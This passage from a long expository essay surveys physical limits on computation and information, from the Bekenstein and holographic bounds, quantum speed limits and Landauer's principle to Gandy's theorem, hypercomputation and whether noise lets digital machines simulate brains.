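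The theorem also proves something narrower than Bekenstein's original claim. Longo (2024), in *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT*, wrote that a complete and rigorous derivation of the original "is not available yet". The paper proves a companion result, that the relative entropy of a state confined to a region of width 2R is at most 2πRE/(ħc). Relative entropy measures how different a state is from empty space, not how many states a region could be in. Hollands, Longo and Morsella (2026), in *Bekenstein's bound for wave packets*, showed the same for waves that start inside a region, but found that the inequality can fail for a wave that extends past the edge unless a boundary correction is added.

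### Whether the bound limits usable information

People often cite Bekenstein's bound as the most information a piece of matter can hold. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call this reading "folklore rather than established fact". One difficulty is that Casini's ΔS can be negative, and nothing can store a negative number of bits. They therefore considered sending a message, a task in which information has an exact meaning.

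In Hayden and Wang's model, Alice is at rest and can act on the whole of space. Bob accelerates at a constant rate, so signals from part of space never reach him, and he experiences the vacuum as warm radiation. Alice sends a message by choosing which of several kinds of particle to create, and Bob has to identify the particle against the noise. The number of ordinary bits that get through stays within Bekenstein's bound for the energy and the region that Bob can observe, and so does the number of quantum bits.

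Zero-bits, a weaker form of quantum information, can exceed the bound. They let Bob check whether a message matches a particular guess, but not read it out. The number of zero-bits Alice can send grows without limit as the number of particle kinds increases, however strong the noise. The bound holds again if Alice is also restricted, so that her region and Bob's overlap only in a strip of width L. All the capacities considered, including that for zero-bits, are then at most 2πLE/(ħc).

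An example from the physicist Don Page shows that restricting Alice alone isn't enough. Alice creates a particle with a small probability p and otherwise does nothing. Halving p halves the average energy, but it reduces the entropy by less than half, because the entropy of a rare event is roughly p ln(1/p). If p is small enough, the entropy exceeds any fixed multiple of the energy. Bob can exploit this only by measuring both inside and outside Alice's region, because the correlations in empty space carry traces of what Alice did.

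These results are mostly favorable to the Planck-Turing limit, because ordinary bits are the right unit for counting distinguishable states. Hayden and Wang also review a result by Bousso that limits how much ordinary information anyone can read by measuring within a region, regardless of how it got there, provided that the signals have at least as much entropy as empty space. But their own calculation covers only one type of channel, and they leave open whether ordinary bits obey the bound in every channel that restricts only the receiver. The zero-bits show that the amount of information in a region depends on what the sender and the receiver can do.

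### How fast matter can change

A memory that never changes computes nothing. Quantum mechanics limits the rate of change as well, and here the limit depends on energy alone.

*The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, by Margolus and Levitin, derives the shortest time a system needs to reach a state that a measurement could distinguish with certainty from its starting state. Any quantum state is a blend of states with definite energies E_n, with weights p_n that add up to 1. Over time, each component rotates at a rate proportional to its energy, so the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t has a real part equal to the sum of p_n cos(E_n t/ħ). The two states are fully distinguishable only when the real and imaginary parts of the overlap are both zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this inequality to each term shows that the overlap cannot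 reach zero before t = πħ/(2E), where E is the average energy. The system can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) such changes per second.

One joule allows about 6 × 10^33 changes per second. A system reaches this rate only by swinging back and forth between two states. A system that runs through a long series of different states takes twice as long per step, so one joule allows it about 3 × 10^33 changes per second.

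The theorem applies to an isolated system with separate energy levels, and E is the energy above the lowest level. It also assumes that each operation ends in a state completely distinguishable from the one before. Few systems reach the limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all that do, and shows that a state can never reach the limit if noise gives every possibility some probability. Lloyd explains that dividing a computer into parts doesn't increase its total speed. If a designer spreads the energy over N logic gates, each gate has one Nth of the energy and runs at one Nth of the speed.

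Writers still quote Bremermann's limit, although it is older and less secure than Margolus and Levitin's theorem, which has a proof. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann argued that no system of mass m can process more than mc²/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant. This is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram, a quarter of the rate that Margolus and Levitin's formula gives for the same energy. He considered the energy needed to communicate a bit and relied on the uncertainty relation between energy and time. According to Lloyd, critics replied that he had misread that relation, which doesn't determine how long it takes to measure an energy, and that he had neglected systems in which several states share the same energy.

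### The heat of erasing a bit

The speed limit depends on the energy a computer contains, not the energy it uses up. In the 1950s John von Neumann supposed that every logical step must turn at least kT ln 2 of energy into heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this minimum applies only to steps that destroy information. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit destroyed.

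Erasing a bit releases heat because the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the difference has to survive somewhere else. If it moves to another part of the memory, the information has not been erased. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it raises their entropy by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat. Flipping a bit has no such minimum heat, because the old value can always be recovered from the new one.

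In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation without destroying information. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and since those are still there, applying the gate again undoes the step. A program built this way leaves intermediate results in memory. To clear them without erasing anything, the machine copies out the answer and runs the program backwards. In principle, reversible computing can therefore avoid entirely the minimum heat that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information, although it needs extra memory and time. Margolus and Levitin's limit still applies, because a reversible gate needs energy while it works, even if that energy is recovered afterwards.

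Every real computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing the information about what went wrong, which unavoidably releases heat. A computer that makes ε errors per second must give off at least εkT ln 2 of heat per second, where T is now the temperature of its surroundings.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre, about the size of a laptop. Its total energy is mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules. If the computer used all of this energy for computation, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

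The memory is harder to estimate, since the exact maximum entropy of a kilogram in a litre depends on unknown physics. Lloyd assumed that the kilogram had turned entirely into light. The entropy of light with energy E in a volume V is (4/3)k(π²V/15ħ³c³)^(1/4) × E^(3/4), which here comes to 2 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, or 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Other kinds of particle would add to this, but even 10,000 times as many kinds would increase the memory only tenfold.

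This is nearly 10^11 times smaller than Bekenstein's bound for the same mass and size. A system approaches that bound only if the typical wavelength of its contents is close to the system's size, and the light in Lloyd's computer has a wavelength billions of times shorter. The table compares the estimates for a litre.

| Estimate | Bits in one litre |
|---|---|
| One kilogram turned into light (Lloyd) | 2 × 10^31 |
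| Bekenstein bound for one kilogram | 1.6 × 10^42 |
| Ordinary fields on the verge of collapse (Chen and Xiao) | about 10^51 |
| Holographic bound | 7 × 10^67 |
| One bit for each Planck-sized cube | 2.4 × 10^101 |

The memory of such a machine would be a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine could remove errors only by radiating them from its surface, so it would have to make fewer than one error in 10^10 operations to avoid overheating. Even then it would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun. Each bit could change about 10^19 times a second, but a signal would take as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to change about ten billion times, so most of the computation would have to happen in parallel. Lloyd also considered a less extreme design that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus of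 ordinary matter, which would hold about 10^25 bits and perform about 10^40 operations per second.

The kilogram becomes a black hole if it is compressed to a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. It still performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, since its energy hasn't changed, but its memory falls to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about five petabytes. A black hole can store more information than anything else of its size, but this one is extremely small. A signal can now cross it in about the time that one bit takes to change, so the computer works serially. It would evaporate after about 10^-19 seconds, having performed some 10^32 operations. Whether anyone could read the answer depends on whether the radiation from an evaporating black hole preserves the information that went in.

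### Ng's relation between speed, memory and the Planck time

A computer can perform more than one operation per Planck time. Lloyd's computer performs about 30 million, which is possible because the operations take place on different bits, each of which changes far more slowly. A limit that involves the Planck time must therefore account for memory as well as speed. Ng derived such a limit in *From computation to black holes and space-time foam*.

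Ng started with clocks. Suppose a clock must run for a total time T and tell the time throughout to within an interval t. Like a clock that times a light signal to a mirror and back, it drifts as it runs, and drifts less if it is heavier. Keeping the drift below the distance that light travels in the time t requires a mass of at least ħT/(c²t²). General relativity sets a maximum mass, because a clock can't resolve an interval shorter than the time light takes to cross a black hole of the same mass, which is roughly Gm/c³. Combining the two conditions gives

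T ≤ t³/t_P²,

where t_P is the Planck time. The more finely a clock divides time, the sooner it must fail. This has no practical importance, since a clock accurate to 10^-15 seconds could still run for 10^34 years.

To get from clocks to computers, Ng treated t as the time for one step and T/t, the number of steps, as roughly the number of bits I that the machine can register. If each bit changes ν times per second, the clock relation becomes Iν² ≤ 1/t_P². The total number of operations per second is Iν, so the same relation also reads

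(operations per second)² / bits ≤ 1/t_P² ≈ 10^86 per second squared.

The limit does not depend on the machine's size or mass. Ng noted that a laptop of the time, with 10^10 operations per second on 10^10 bits, reached only 10^10. A one-kilogram black hole reaches the limit, with about 10^51 operations per second on 10^16 bits, in agreement with Lloyd.

Ng's formula is the closest thing in physics to a limit that ties computation to the Planck scale. It implies that a computer with a single bit could change it about once per Planck time. For larger memories, the maximum speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of bits. But Ng's derivation holds only for times much longer than the Planck time, so it does not cover the single-bit case.

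The more serious restriction is that the relation covers only what Ng called simple computers, which don't consist of separate parts. Two black holes side by side perform twice as many operations on twice as many bits as one. The square of the operations goes up by a factor of four while the bits only double, so the pair exceeds the limit by a factor of two, and a thousand black holes exceed it by a factor of a thousand. Ng acknowledged the problem for clocks, where a team that takes turns can outlast any single clock, and accepted the restriction as "the price we have to pay" for a universal formula. Brains and ordinary computers consist of separate parts, so the relation doesn't apply to them as wholes. The step from clocks to memory is also loose, because a clock that counts a thousand ticks needs about ten bits to record the count, rather than a thousand. The match with black holes suggests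 that the formula is right for them, and Ng thought it very likely that nothing else reaches the limit.

Ng applied the same reasoning to measuring a distance R with a clock and a mirror, and found an uncertainty of at least the cube root of the product of R and the square of the Planck length. For one metre this is about 6 × 10^-24 metres, far larger than the Planck length. If a region can't be divided into cubes smaller than that, the maximum number of cubes grows with its surface area, as the holographic bound requires. Ng also conjectured that the uncertainty is a real fluctuation of space, but the relation for black-hole computers doesn't depend on this.

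### Computing in an accelerating universe

The limits on speed don't determine how long a computer can keep running. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman worked out how the accelerating expansion of the universe limits all future computation. Galaxies beyond a certain distance recede so fast that nothing sent from here can ever reach them, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, even with unlimited time.

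Krauss and Starkman imagined a shell of machines that spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light, turns all the matter it meets into radiation and beams the radiation home. The expansion of the universe weakens the beams, and those from too far away never arrive. About 3.5 × 10^67 joules could reach home, roughly one sixty-fourth of the energy of the matter inside the horizon. An accelerating universe has a minimum temperature, around 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, because its horizon radiates much as a black hole's does. If processing each bit uses kT ln 2 of energy at that temperature, the energy collected is enough to process 1.35 × 10^120 bits. If the machines instead stayed where they were and sent home only their results, they could process about a sixth as many bits. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, it would reach the limit within 600 years.

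The result assumes that the energy of empty space stays constant. If the acceleration grows with time, the limit is much stricter. The result also assumes that every bit processed uses at least Landauer's minimum energy, which a reversible computer could avoid except when erasing. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes an earlier exchange in which the physicist Freeman Dyson defended the possibility of endless life against Krauss and Starkman by replacing digital computers with analogue ones, although his scheme still fails if the acceleration continues. Krauss and Starkman add that if consciousness involves processing information, their limit would also restrict how long consciousness can last, but calculating that time requires knowing how many bits per second a conscious being needs.

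### Finite information, finite speed and discrete space

None of the limits above needs space or time to be discrete. Casini's proof uses fields in continuous space, and Margolus and Levitin's uses continuous time. It therefore makes sense to look for ultimate limits of computation even if space and time are continuous, although *Can we debug the Universe?* (2009) doubts this in its criticism of Ng's project. A quantum system passes smoothly from one distinguishable state to the next through infinitely many others that partly overlap with both. The shortest time between distinguishable states depends on the system's energy, and for most systems it is unrelated to the Planck time.

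Even if space is discrete, information is finite only if each cell has a finite number of states.

Limits on how fast a system can change and how much information it can hold are also independent. A single atom in endless empty space has limited energy, so it changes at a limited rate, but it could be in any of infinitely many places. A system with only two states holds one bit, but quantum mechanics sets no maximum on how fast it can switch, because more energy always allows a higher rate.

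Gravity supplies the missing assumption for both. If a litre of space collapses into a black hole once it contains seven times the mass of the Earth, then its energy has a maximum, and so does its speed, at around 10^76 changes per second. The holographic bound limits its information to 7 × 10^67 bits. But the Planck-Turing limit requires a finite list of states, which finite entropy doesn't guarantee. An oscillator with a fixed average energy has finite entropy, although each of its infinitely many energy levels has some small probability. The list is finite only if the holographic bound is read more strongly, as a limit on how many independent ways a region can vary. *The Holographic Principle for General Backgrounds* proposes this reading, and explains that the light-ray version of the bound works equally well forwards and backwards in time, which would be mysterious for a law about entropy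 alone. This argument is theoretical, and no experiment has yet tested it. The claim that a region has finitely many states therefore depends more on what physicists believe about black holes than on whether space has a smallest length.

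## Whether finite grain makes physics computable

The next step in the argument is that a Turing machine can reproduce any bounded region that has finitely many states. This requires assumptions about the laws of nature as well as the number of states. However, a computer can imitate many continuous systems so closely that nobody could tell the difference, because noise hides their finest detail. Turing used a version of this point in 1950.

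### Turing's reply to the argument from continuity

Turing (1950) thought nature was continuous rather than grainy, writing that "everything really moves continuously". A light switch passes through intermediate positions between off and on, so calling it a device with two states is a fiction, but a convenient one because small disturbances make no difference to a switch. Elsewhere in nature, small disturbances can grow. Turing's example was that displacing an electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

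The nervous system seems to be sensitive in this way, since a small error in the size of the impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse leaving it. A critic might therefore argue that no discrete-state machine could mimic the brain. Turing answered with the example of a differential analyser, a simpler machine that represents numbers by continuous quantities. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for the value of π, but it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 5, 15, 55, 19 and 6 per cent. The interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

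The reply is convincing about behaviour, because every interrogator has limited precision. It doesn't settle anything about experience, since two machines can give the same answers with the same probabilities while working differently inside. Turing answered the objection about consciousness separately, arguing that anyone who says we must be a machine to know that it thinks should, by the same standard, doubt that other people think. That is a reason to give machines that behave like people the benefit of the doubt, but it doesn't show whether the detail a digital copy omits matters to experience.

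### Gandy's theorem

A Turing machine has a finite set of symbols because, as Duwell explains in *Physics and Computation*, the human clerk it imitates can distinguish only finitely many. Nature might not share the clerk's limits. In 1980 Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's only PhD student, looked for physical assumptions that would make a mechanism computable anyway. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, restate them as five hypotheses:

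- The laws and the possible states are the same everywhere in space.
- The laws are the same at all times.
- A region of finite size has finitely many states.
- Information travels at a finite speed.
- At the start, everything outside some finite region is blank, and a blank place with blank surroundings stays blank.

The proof begins by dividing space into equal cubes, each with the same finite list of possible states. Over a short enough time step, information can reach a cube only from its neighbourhood, so the cube's next state depends on a fixed number of nearby cubes. If each cube has n possible states and the neighbourhood contains r cubes, the rule can be written as a table of n^r lines, and the same table works everywhere and at all times. In the Game of Life, each cell has two possible states and its next state depends on itself and eight neighbours, so the table has 2^9 = 512 lines.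 Only finitely many cubes are ever non-blank, so a Turing machine can write down the state of the whole world, apply the table to each cube and repeat.

Arrighi and Dowek show that the conclusion can fail if any one of the five hypotheses is missing. Their counterexamples use problems such as the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve it. If the laws of physics changed with time, a lamp could switch at the nth second if the nth program eventually halts, and otherwise stay as it is. The lamp would have only two states, but no Turing machine could predict it. If the laws varied from place to place, a row of lamps could do this all at once, with the nth lamp switching if the nth program halts. If a single cell could hold any whole number, a law could turn the number n into the answer for the nth program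 in one step.

Finite grain alone is therefore not enough to make physics computable. The Planck-Turing limit also requires a fixed rule. Assuming such a rule is much safer than assuming a smallest length, because physicists already rely on it in almost all their work.

A finite table of states is enough to make a bounded region with fixed laws computable, so the argument doesn't need Gandy's theorem there. But "computable" then means very little. A list of which of the first million programs halt is finite, so some Turing machine contains it, even if nobody ever finds out which one. Aaronson's *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis* mentions the familiar complaint that the thesis is an "infinite" claim about a finite world. Gandy's theorem is more informative because it gives a single finite rule for a world that can keep growing.

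### Continuous amplitudes in a finite state space

Even the simplest quantum system violates Gandy's third hypothesis. The state of a quantum bit, or qubit, is a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are complex numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². These probabilities must add up to 1, but the amplitudes can otherwise take any values, so a qubit has infinitely many possible states.

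A qubit has infinitely many possible states, but its state space has only two dimensions, because no measurement can perfectly distinguish more than two of those states. The number of dimensions is the number of independent directions, so a space can have two dimensions and infinitely many points, as a sheet of paper does. When time is continuous, quantum theory requires any change from 0 to 1 to be smooth, so the qubit's amplitudes have to be continuous. Margolus (2011), in *The finite-state character of physical dynamics*, counts distinct states in a similar way and relates a system's energy and momentum to the greatest number of distinct states it can have in a given time or distance.

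Arrighi and Dowek therefore replaced "finitely many states" with the requirement that any measurement of a finite region has finitely many possible outcomes. They also restricted amplitudes to a suitable computable set, such as fractions combined with √2. Without such a restriction, the digits of a single amplitude could encode the solution to the halting problem, and an experimenter could estimate that amplitude ever more precisely by preparing and measuring the same state many times.

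The harder part of the proof concerns entanglement. The separate states of two entangled particles don't determine the state of the pair, so a rule for each cube doesn't automatically give a rule for the whole. Arrighi and Dowek solve this with a theorem about unitary evolution, which is reversible and preserves probability. They give every cube a spare partner, and combine one time step, its reverse, and a swap between a cube and its partner. The step and its reverse cancel everywhere except near that cube, so the combination is a local operation. Applying the same operation at every cube carries out the whole step, and a Turing machine can calculate each application.

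Quantum theory by itself doesn't guarantee computability. The physicist Michael Nielsen noticed that its basic rules permit an operation that takes a number n and a bit, and flips the bit exactly when the nth program halts. The rules permit this because the operation is reversible. Arrighi and Dowek's theorem excludes it by requiring uniform laws and a finite speed of information. But the proof also assumes that space divides into cells and that time moves in steps, and Arrighi and Dowek ask whether space can be divided this way without giving some directions a special status.

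Aaronson's argument for computability doesn't need cells. If the strong reading of the holographic bound is correct, a region's state space has a finite number of dimensions, equivalent to perhaps 10^69 qubits per square metre of its surface. A classical computer can then store all the amplitudes to any desired precision. Ten qubits have 2^10 = 1,024 amplitudes. Rounding introduces a small error at every step, but unitary evolution never moves two states further apart, so earlier errors don't grow and the total is at most their sum. If each step is accurate to one part in 10^12, a million steps produce a total error of at most one part in a million. About 50 bits per number are enough for this. However, the memory needed doubles with every extra qubit, because the number of amplitudes doubles.

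Rounding gives a close approximation, not an exact copy. According to *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the physicist David Deutsch made the same distinction in 1985. Turing machines can't perfectly simulate continuous classical systems, since these involve uncomputable real numbers, but they might simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. An approximation is enough for the argument about machine minds, unless experience depends on infinitely many digits.

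Aaronson's argument depends on the physics of gravity. Ordinary quantum field theory assigns infinitely many qubits to any region, and the number becomes finite only when gravity is included. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Hossenfelder replied that she was claiming only that nobody yet knows how to do such a simulation, not that it was impossible. Both can be right, because Aaronson's argument shows that a program exists if the state space is finite, whereas Hossenfelder was asking physicists to produce the program.

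### Zuse's thesis

Konrad Zuse, who built the first working general-purpose programmable digital computer in 1941, made a much stronger claim in a 1969 book. He proposed that the universe is itself a digital computer, a grid of cells like the Game of Life, and that particles are patterns moving across it.

Copeland and colleagues believe this is false. A defender would have to show that all known physics could emerge from one underlying computation, find evidence that the computation takes place, and say what carries it out. They concentrate on the last problem. John Conway played the Game of Life with plastic counters on a Go board, and the counters had to exist before the game could begin, so they couldn't be patterns within it. Similarly, if everything physicists know about is a pattern in the universe's computation, the hardware that runs it must be something outside known physics.

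A defender of Zuse's thesis can postulate an unknown material that implements the computation, but has no evidence for it. The physicist Max Tegmark suggests that mathematical objects implement it, and Copeland and colleagues object that these are timeless, whereas a computation is a series of changes. John Wheeler's idea that observers help to create the bits is circular, because observers are physical and would have to emerge from the computation. A defender could also say that the hardware is unknowable, but this leaves the question unanswered. Copeland and colleagues don't think these objections refute the thesis, and they allow that physicists might one day have reason to accept it if it proved useful enough.

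The Planck-Turing limit doesn't depend on Zuse's thesis. The limit means that a Turing machine could reproduce a region, not that the region is a computer or that anyone is simulating it. In Aaronson's comparison, a computable universe doesn't need a larger computer to compute it, just as a curved spacetime doesn't need a larger flat space to curve in.

### Infinite computations in a finite time

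A hypercomputer is a machine that computes something no Turing machine can. The simplest design takes half a second for its first step, a quarter for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps in one second, so it can solve the halting problem by running a program and checking whether it stops.

Margolus and Levitin's limit implies that each step would need at least twice as much energy as the one before. The 144th step would last less than a Planck time, during which light travels less than a Planck length. A machine small enough to finish the step in that time would contain enough energy to collapse into a black hole. Aaronson expects many other hypercomputers to fail for the same reason. Penrose thinks quantum gravity is where physics becomes uncomputable, but Aaronson considers it more likely to explain why nature is computable.

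A less obvious design uses relativity. An ordinary computer stays outside a rotating black hole and runs a program forever. An observer writes down "never halts" and then dives in. If the program stops, the computer sends a signal, and the observer changes the answer. In certain solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, the observer reaches a moment when the computer's whole infinite future lies in their past, so they receive any signal within a finite time by their own clock.

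Copeland and colleagues use this machine to criticise Gandy. It consists of two ordinary digital computers, and its signals never travel faster than light, so it satisfies the physical assumptions he started from. His proof also assumed that each stage of a process follows from the stage just before it. No stage comes just before the observer's final answer, "never halts", because that answer depends on the absence of a signal at every one of infinitely many stages, none of which is the last.

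Whether such a machine is physically possible is another matter. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, examined several versions and found that quantum effects spoil them all. The simplest takes place in ordinary flat space. An observer who accelerates away and returns ages less than a computer left at home, so the computer seems to have run faster. But an accelerating observer also experiences empty space as warm, which is known as the Unruh effect. If the observer can survive temperatures up to T, then in a time τ by their own clock the speed-up α satisfies

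ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ.

At 300 kelvin, this limit allows a speed-up by a factor of about e^(10^14) in one second. Reaching that temperature takes an acceleration nearly 10^22 times that of gravity at the Earth's surface. The allowed speed-up is very large but finite, and solving the halting problem requires an infinite one.

The black-hole version fails because black holes evaporate. Surrounding the hole with radiation at its own temperature could prevent this, but the computer would sit in that radiation too and, given unlimited time, would almost certainly meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it. The observer must also cross an inner horizon to collect the full result, and a proposed principle of quantum gravity implies that anything trying to cross will burn up. This second difficulty relies on conjecture, unlike the first, which rests on well-understood physics. Borsten and Kim also set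 aside observers made purely of information, who could travel as a light signal and experience no time. Such observers are a loophole in their formula, but they don't by themselves give the computer at home infinite time.

### Equations with uncomputable solutions

Some exceptions involve ordinary continuous equations. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the wave equation in three dimensions can have an uncomputable solution even when the initial conditions are computable. If nature followed the equation exactly and such conditions could occur, a wave would do something that no Turing machine could calculate.

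Gandy (1993), in *On the Impossibility of Using Analogue Machines to Calculate Non-Computable Functions*, examined whether anyone could exploit this. In one of his examples, also from Pour-El and Richards, a computer lists all the programs that halt, in the order it discovers them. If program j is the nth on the list, the designer adds a tiny bump to a curve, centred on the time 2^-j, with a height of 4^-j and a width of about 2^-(n+j). The resulting curve is the rate of change of another curve that is computable. The designer feeds the computable curve into a circuit as a changing current, and a second circuit responds to its rate of change. An observer can then learn whether program j halts by checking whether the second circuit shows a current at time 2^-j.

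The bump for program j has a reasonable height, but its width depends on n, and n can be enormous. If the program is the thousandth to appear, the observer must time the reading to about 2^-1000 seconds, and the current fed into the circuit must be about as accurate. A Planck time is about 2^-144 seconds, so a smallest time near the Planck scale would rule out the measurement. Noise in the circuit would ruin it well before the required precision reached that scale.

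Gandy's objection doesn't rely on any particular limit on precision. To build the machine for the first J programs, the designer must know how precise to make it, and therefore how far down the list any of those programs might appear. No Turing machine can calculate this in general. A designer who knew it wouldn't need the machine, because a digital computer could produce the list up to that point and check. Gandy thought the same reasoning applied to the wave equation. He presented his conclusion as a challenge to inventors, because proving it would require a precise definition of "analogue machine".

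His argument shows that nobody could use such a system as a calculator, but not that nature contains no uncomputable waves. *The Church-Turing Thesis* leaves open whether the required starting conditions are physically possible, and reports no evidence that they occur.

The same survey describes a different kind of uncomputability. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for every description of how the atoms in a material interact, whether there is a gap between the material's lowest energy and the next. Their proof concerns an infinite series of larger and larger grids of atoms. A computer might still be able to simulate each grid, just as it can run a program step by step without being able to tell whether the program will ever stop. The difficulty can't arise for a single finite-state machine with known rules. A machine with N states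 must return to an earlier state within N steps, so running it for that long shows everything it will ever do.

### Infinitely precise neural networks

The exception most relevant to brains comes from Hava Siegelmann, who showed in the 1990s, partly with Eduardo Sontag, that an idealised neural network with finitely many units could compute functions that no Turing machine can. This requires the weights on its connections, which set how strongly one unit influences another, to be real numbers with infinitely many digits.

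One such weight could be a number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. The network doubles the number. If the result is at least 1, the first digit was 1, and the network subtracts 1. It repeats these steps for each later digit. The weight already contains the solution to the halting problem, and the network only reads it out.

Noise prevents this because every doubling also doubles the error. If the weight is accurate to one part in a thousand, ten doublings make the error as large as the whole range, and the remaining digits are meaningless. Halving the noise gives the network only one more digit. *Cognition and the power of continuous dynamical systems* considers three arguments that such networks are physically impossible and accepts only the argument from noise, which reduces the networks' power to that of traditional automata. Eliasmith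 similarly concludes that continuity gives the nervous system no special computational advantage, and adds that discrete systems can reproduce the useful properties of chaos.

The noise must affect the weight itself. If the weight stayed constant and only the readings were noisy, the network could recover any number of digits by averaging enough readings. A real connection drifts, so its later digits don't stay the same long enough to average. Finite information would rule out unlimited precision entirely, because a connection with finitely many distinguishable states can't store infinitely many digits, however stable it is.

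### The number of levels in a noisy voltage

Gandy defined a quantity's precision ratio as the largest value it can take divided by the accuracy with which anyone can control or measure it. For example, a voltage that varies over a range of 96 millivolts, with random noise whose standard deviation is 0.5 millivolts, has a precision ratio of about 192.

To store a message in this voltage, an engineer has to space the levels widely enough that noise rarely causes one to be read as another. If they are 3 millivolts apart, a reading falls closer to the wrong level only when the noise exceeds 1.5 millivolts, which happens in fewer than three of every thousand readings. The range has room for 32 levels at this spacing, so the voltage can store log2 32 = 5 bits.

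Simulating the voltage takes more bits than this, because rounding to the nearest 3 millivolts would change the odds of what happens next. Suppose a computer instead rounds to steps of 0.005 millivolts, a hundredth of the noise, and adds random numbers to imitate the noise. The 19,200 levels then take 15 bits to encode. Rounding moves the voltage by at most 0.0025 millivolts. Someone guessing from one reading whether the voltage was the original or the rounded one would be right about 50.1 per cent of the time.

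Averaging would eventually reveal the difference, but the shift would equal the remaining noise only after about 40,000 readings of the same voltage. Each additional bit halves the shift and quadruples the number of readings needed. With ten more bits, the observer would need about 40 billion.

Turing's nerve cell raises a further difficulty, because small differences in it may grow. Suppose that they double every ten milliseconds. The rounding error would then grow to span the whole range in about 150 milliseconds, and the simulation would no longer match the original. But a difference the size of the noise would span the range in about 80 milliseconds, so an identical copy of the original circuit, with its own noise, would diverge from the original even sooner than the simulation would.

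### Chalmers's argument from noise

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers uses the same reasoning to defend computational functionalism. He defines a system's organisation as its pattern of cause and effect, described by its parts, their possible states, and how they affect one another. He argues that a mind can't lose its experience while keeping its organisation, although an aeroplane can keep its organisation without flying. His argument is that if chips with the same function gradually replaced a person's neurons, the person would have to be able to notice any change in their experience, but they couldn't notice one because their organisation would be the same.

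A digital computer can copy a brain's organisation exactly only if each part has finitely many relevant states. Critics object that a brain's parts vary continuously. Chalmers replies that a discrete description can approximate a continuous process to any accuracy, and that mental processes are unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of any quantity, because noise would obscure such small differences. A simulation may not do exactly what a particular brain does on a particular occasion, but it will do something the brain might have done if its noise had been slightly different. If anyone still insists on continuity, Chalmers is willing to extend his definition of computation to real numbers.

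The argument is strong as an account of abilities. If a brain can do something reliably, the ability can't depend on digits that change at random from moment to moment. The simulation must be finer than the noise in the most precise quantity the brain uses, and that noise may be smaller than the noise in a single cell. For example, averaging over a hundred cells with independent noise is ten times as precise as relying on one, but the simulation needs only a little over three more bits to match it. The argument doesn't depend on the Planck length, and would work equally well if space were perfectly smooth, as long as brains were noisy.

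The argument from noise is less conclusive about a particular experience. Chalmers shows that a simulation can go through an episode that the brain might have gone through, but the actual episode could differ from it in some detail below the level of the noise. The person couldn't reliably remember, report or act on such a detail. Someone who believes that experience can vary without affecting anything a person can do will not accept that the simulation has captured everything, and noise alone can't prove them wrong.

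## How far brains and computers lie from the limits

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and has a volume of about 1,260 cubic centimetres, the same as a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres. Wikipedia's *Bekenstein bound* uses this sphere to calculate that about 2.6 × 10^42 bits would be enough to recreate a brain perfectly, down to the quantum level. That is about 10^27 times what the brain's synapses probably store. Computers are also far below their limits, so it is hard to see how a limit near the Planck scale could separate brains from computers.

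### What a brain-sized sphere can hold

The sphere has a volume of 1.26 × 10^-3 cubic metres, and a cube one Planck length on a side has a volume of 4.2 × 10^-105 cubic metres, so the sphere contains about 3 × 10^101 such cubes. Its surface area is 0.056 square metres, which gives a holographic bound of 7.8 × 10^67 bits. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) gives the constant in the Bekenstein bound as 2.577 × 10^43 bits per kilogram and metre. Multiplying this constant by the mass of 1.5 kilograms and the radius of 0.067 metres confirms Wikipedia's figure.

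A brain is mostly water, so we can estimate its ordinary entropy from that of water. A kilogram of water at body temperature has an entropy of about 4,050 joules per kelvin. Treating the whole brain as water gives about 6 × 10^26 bits, or 13 bits per molecule. Specifying the exact arrangement of the brain's molecules would take about that much information. The estimate is slightly high, since fats and proteins have less entropy per kilogram than water.

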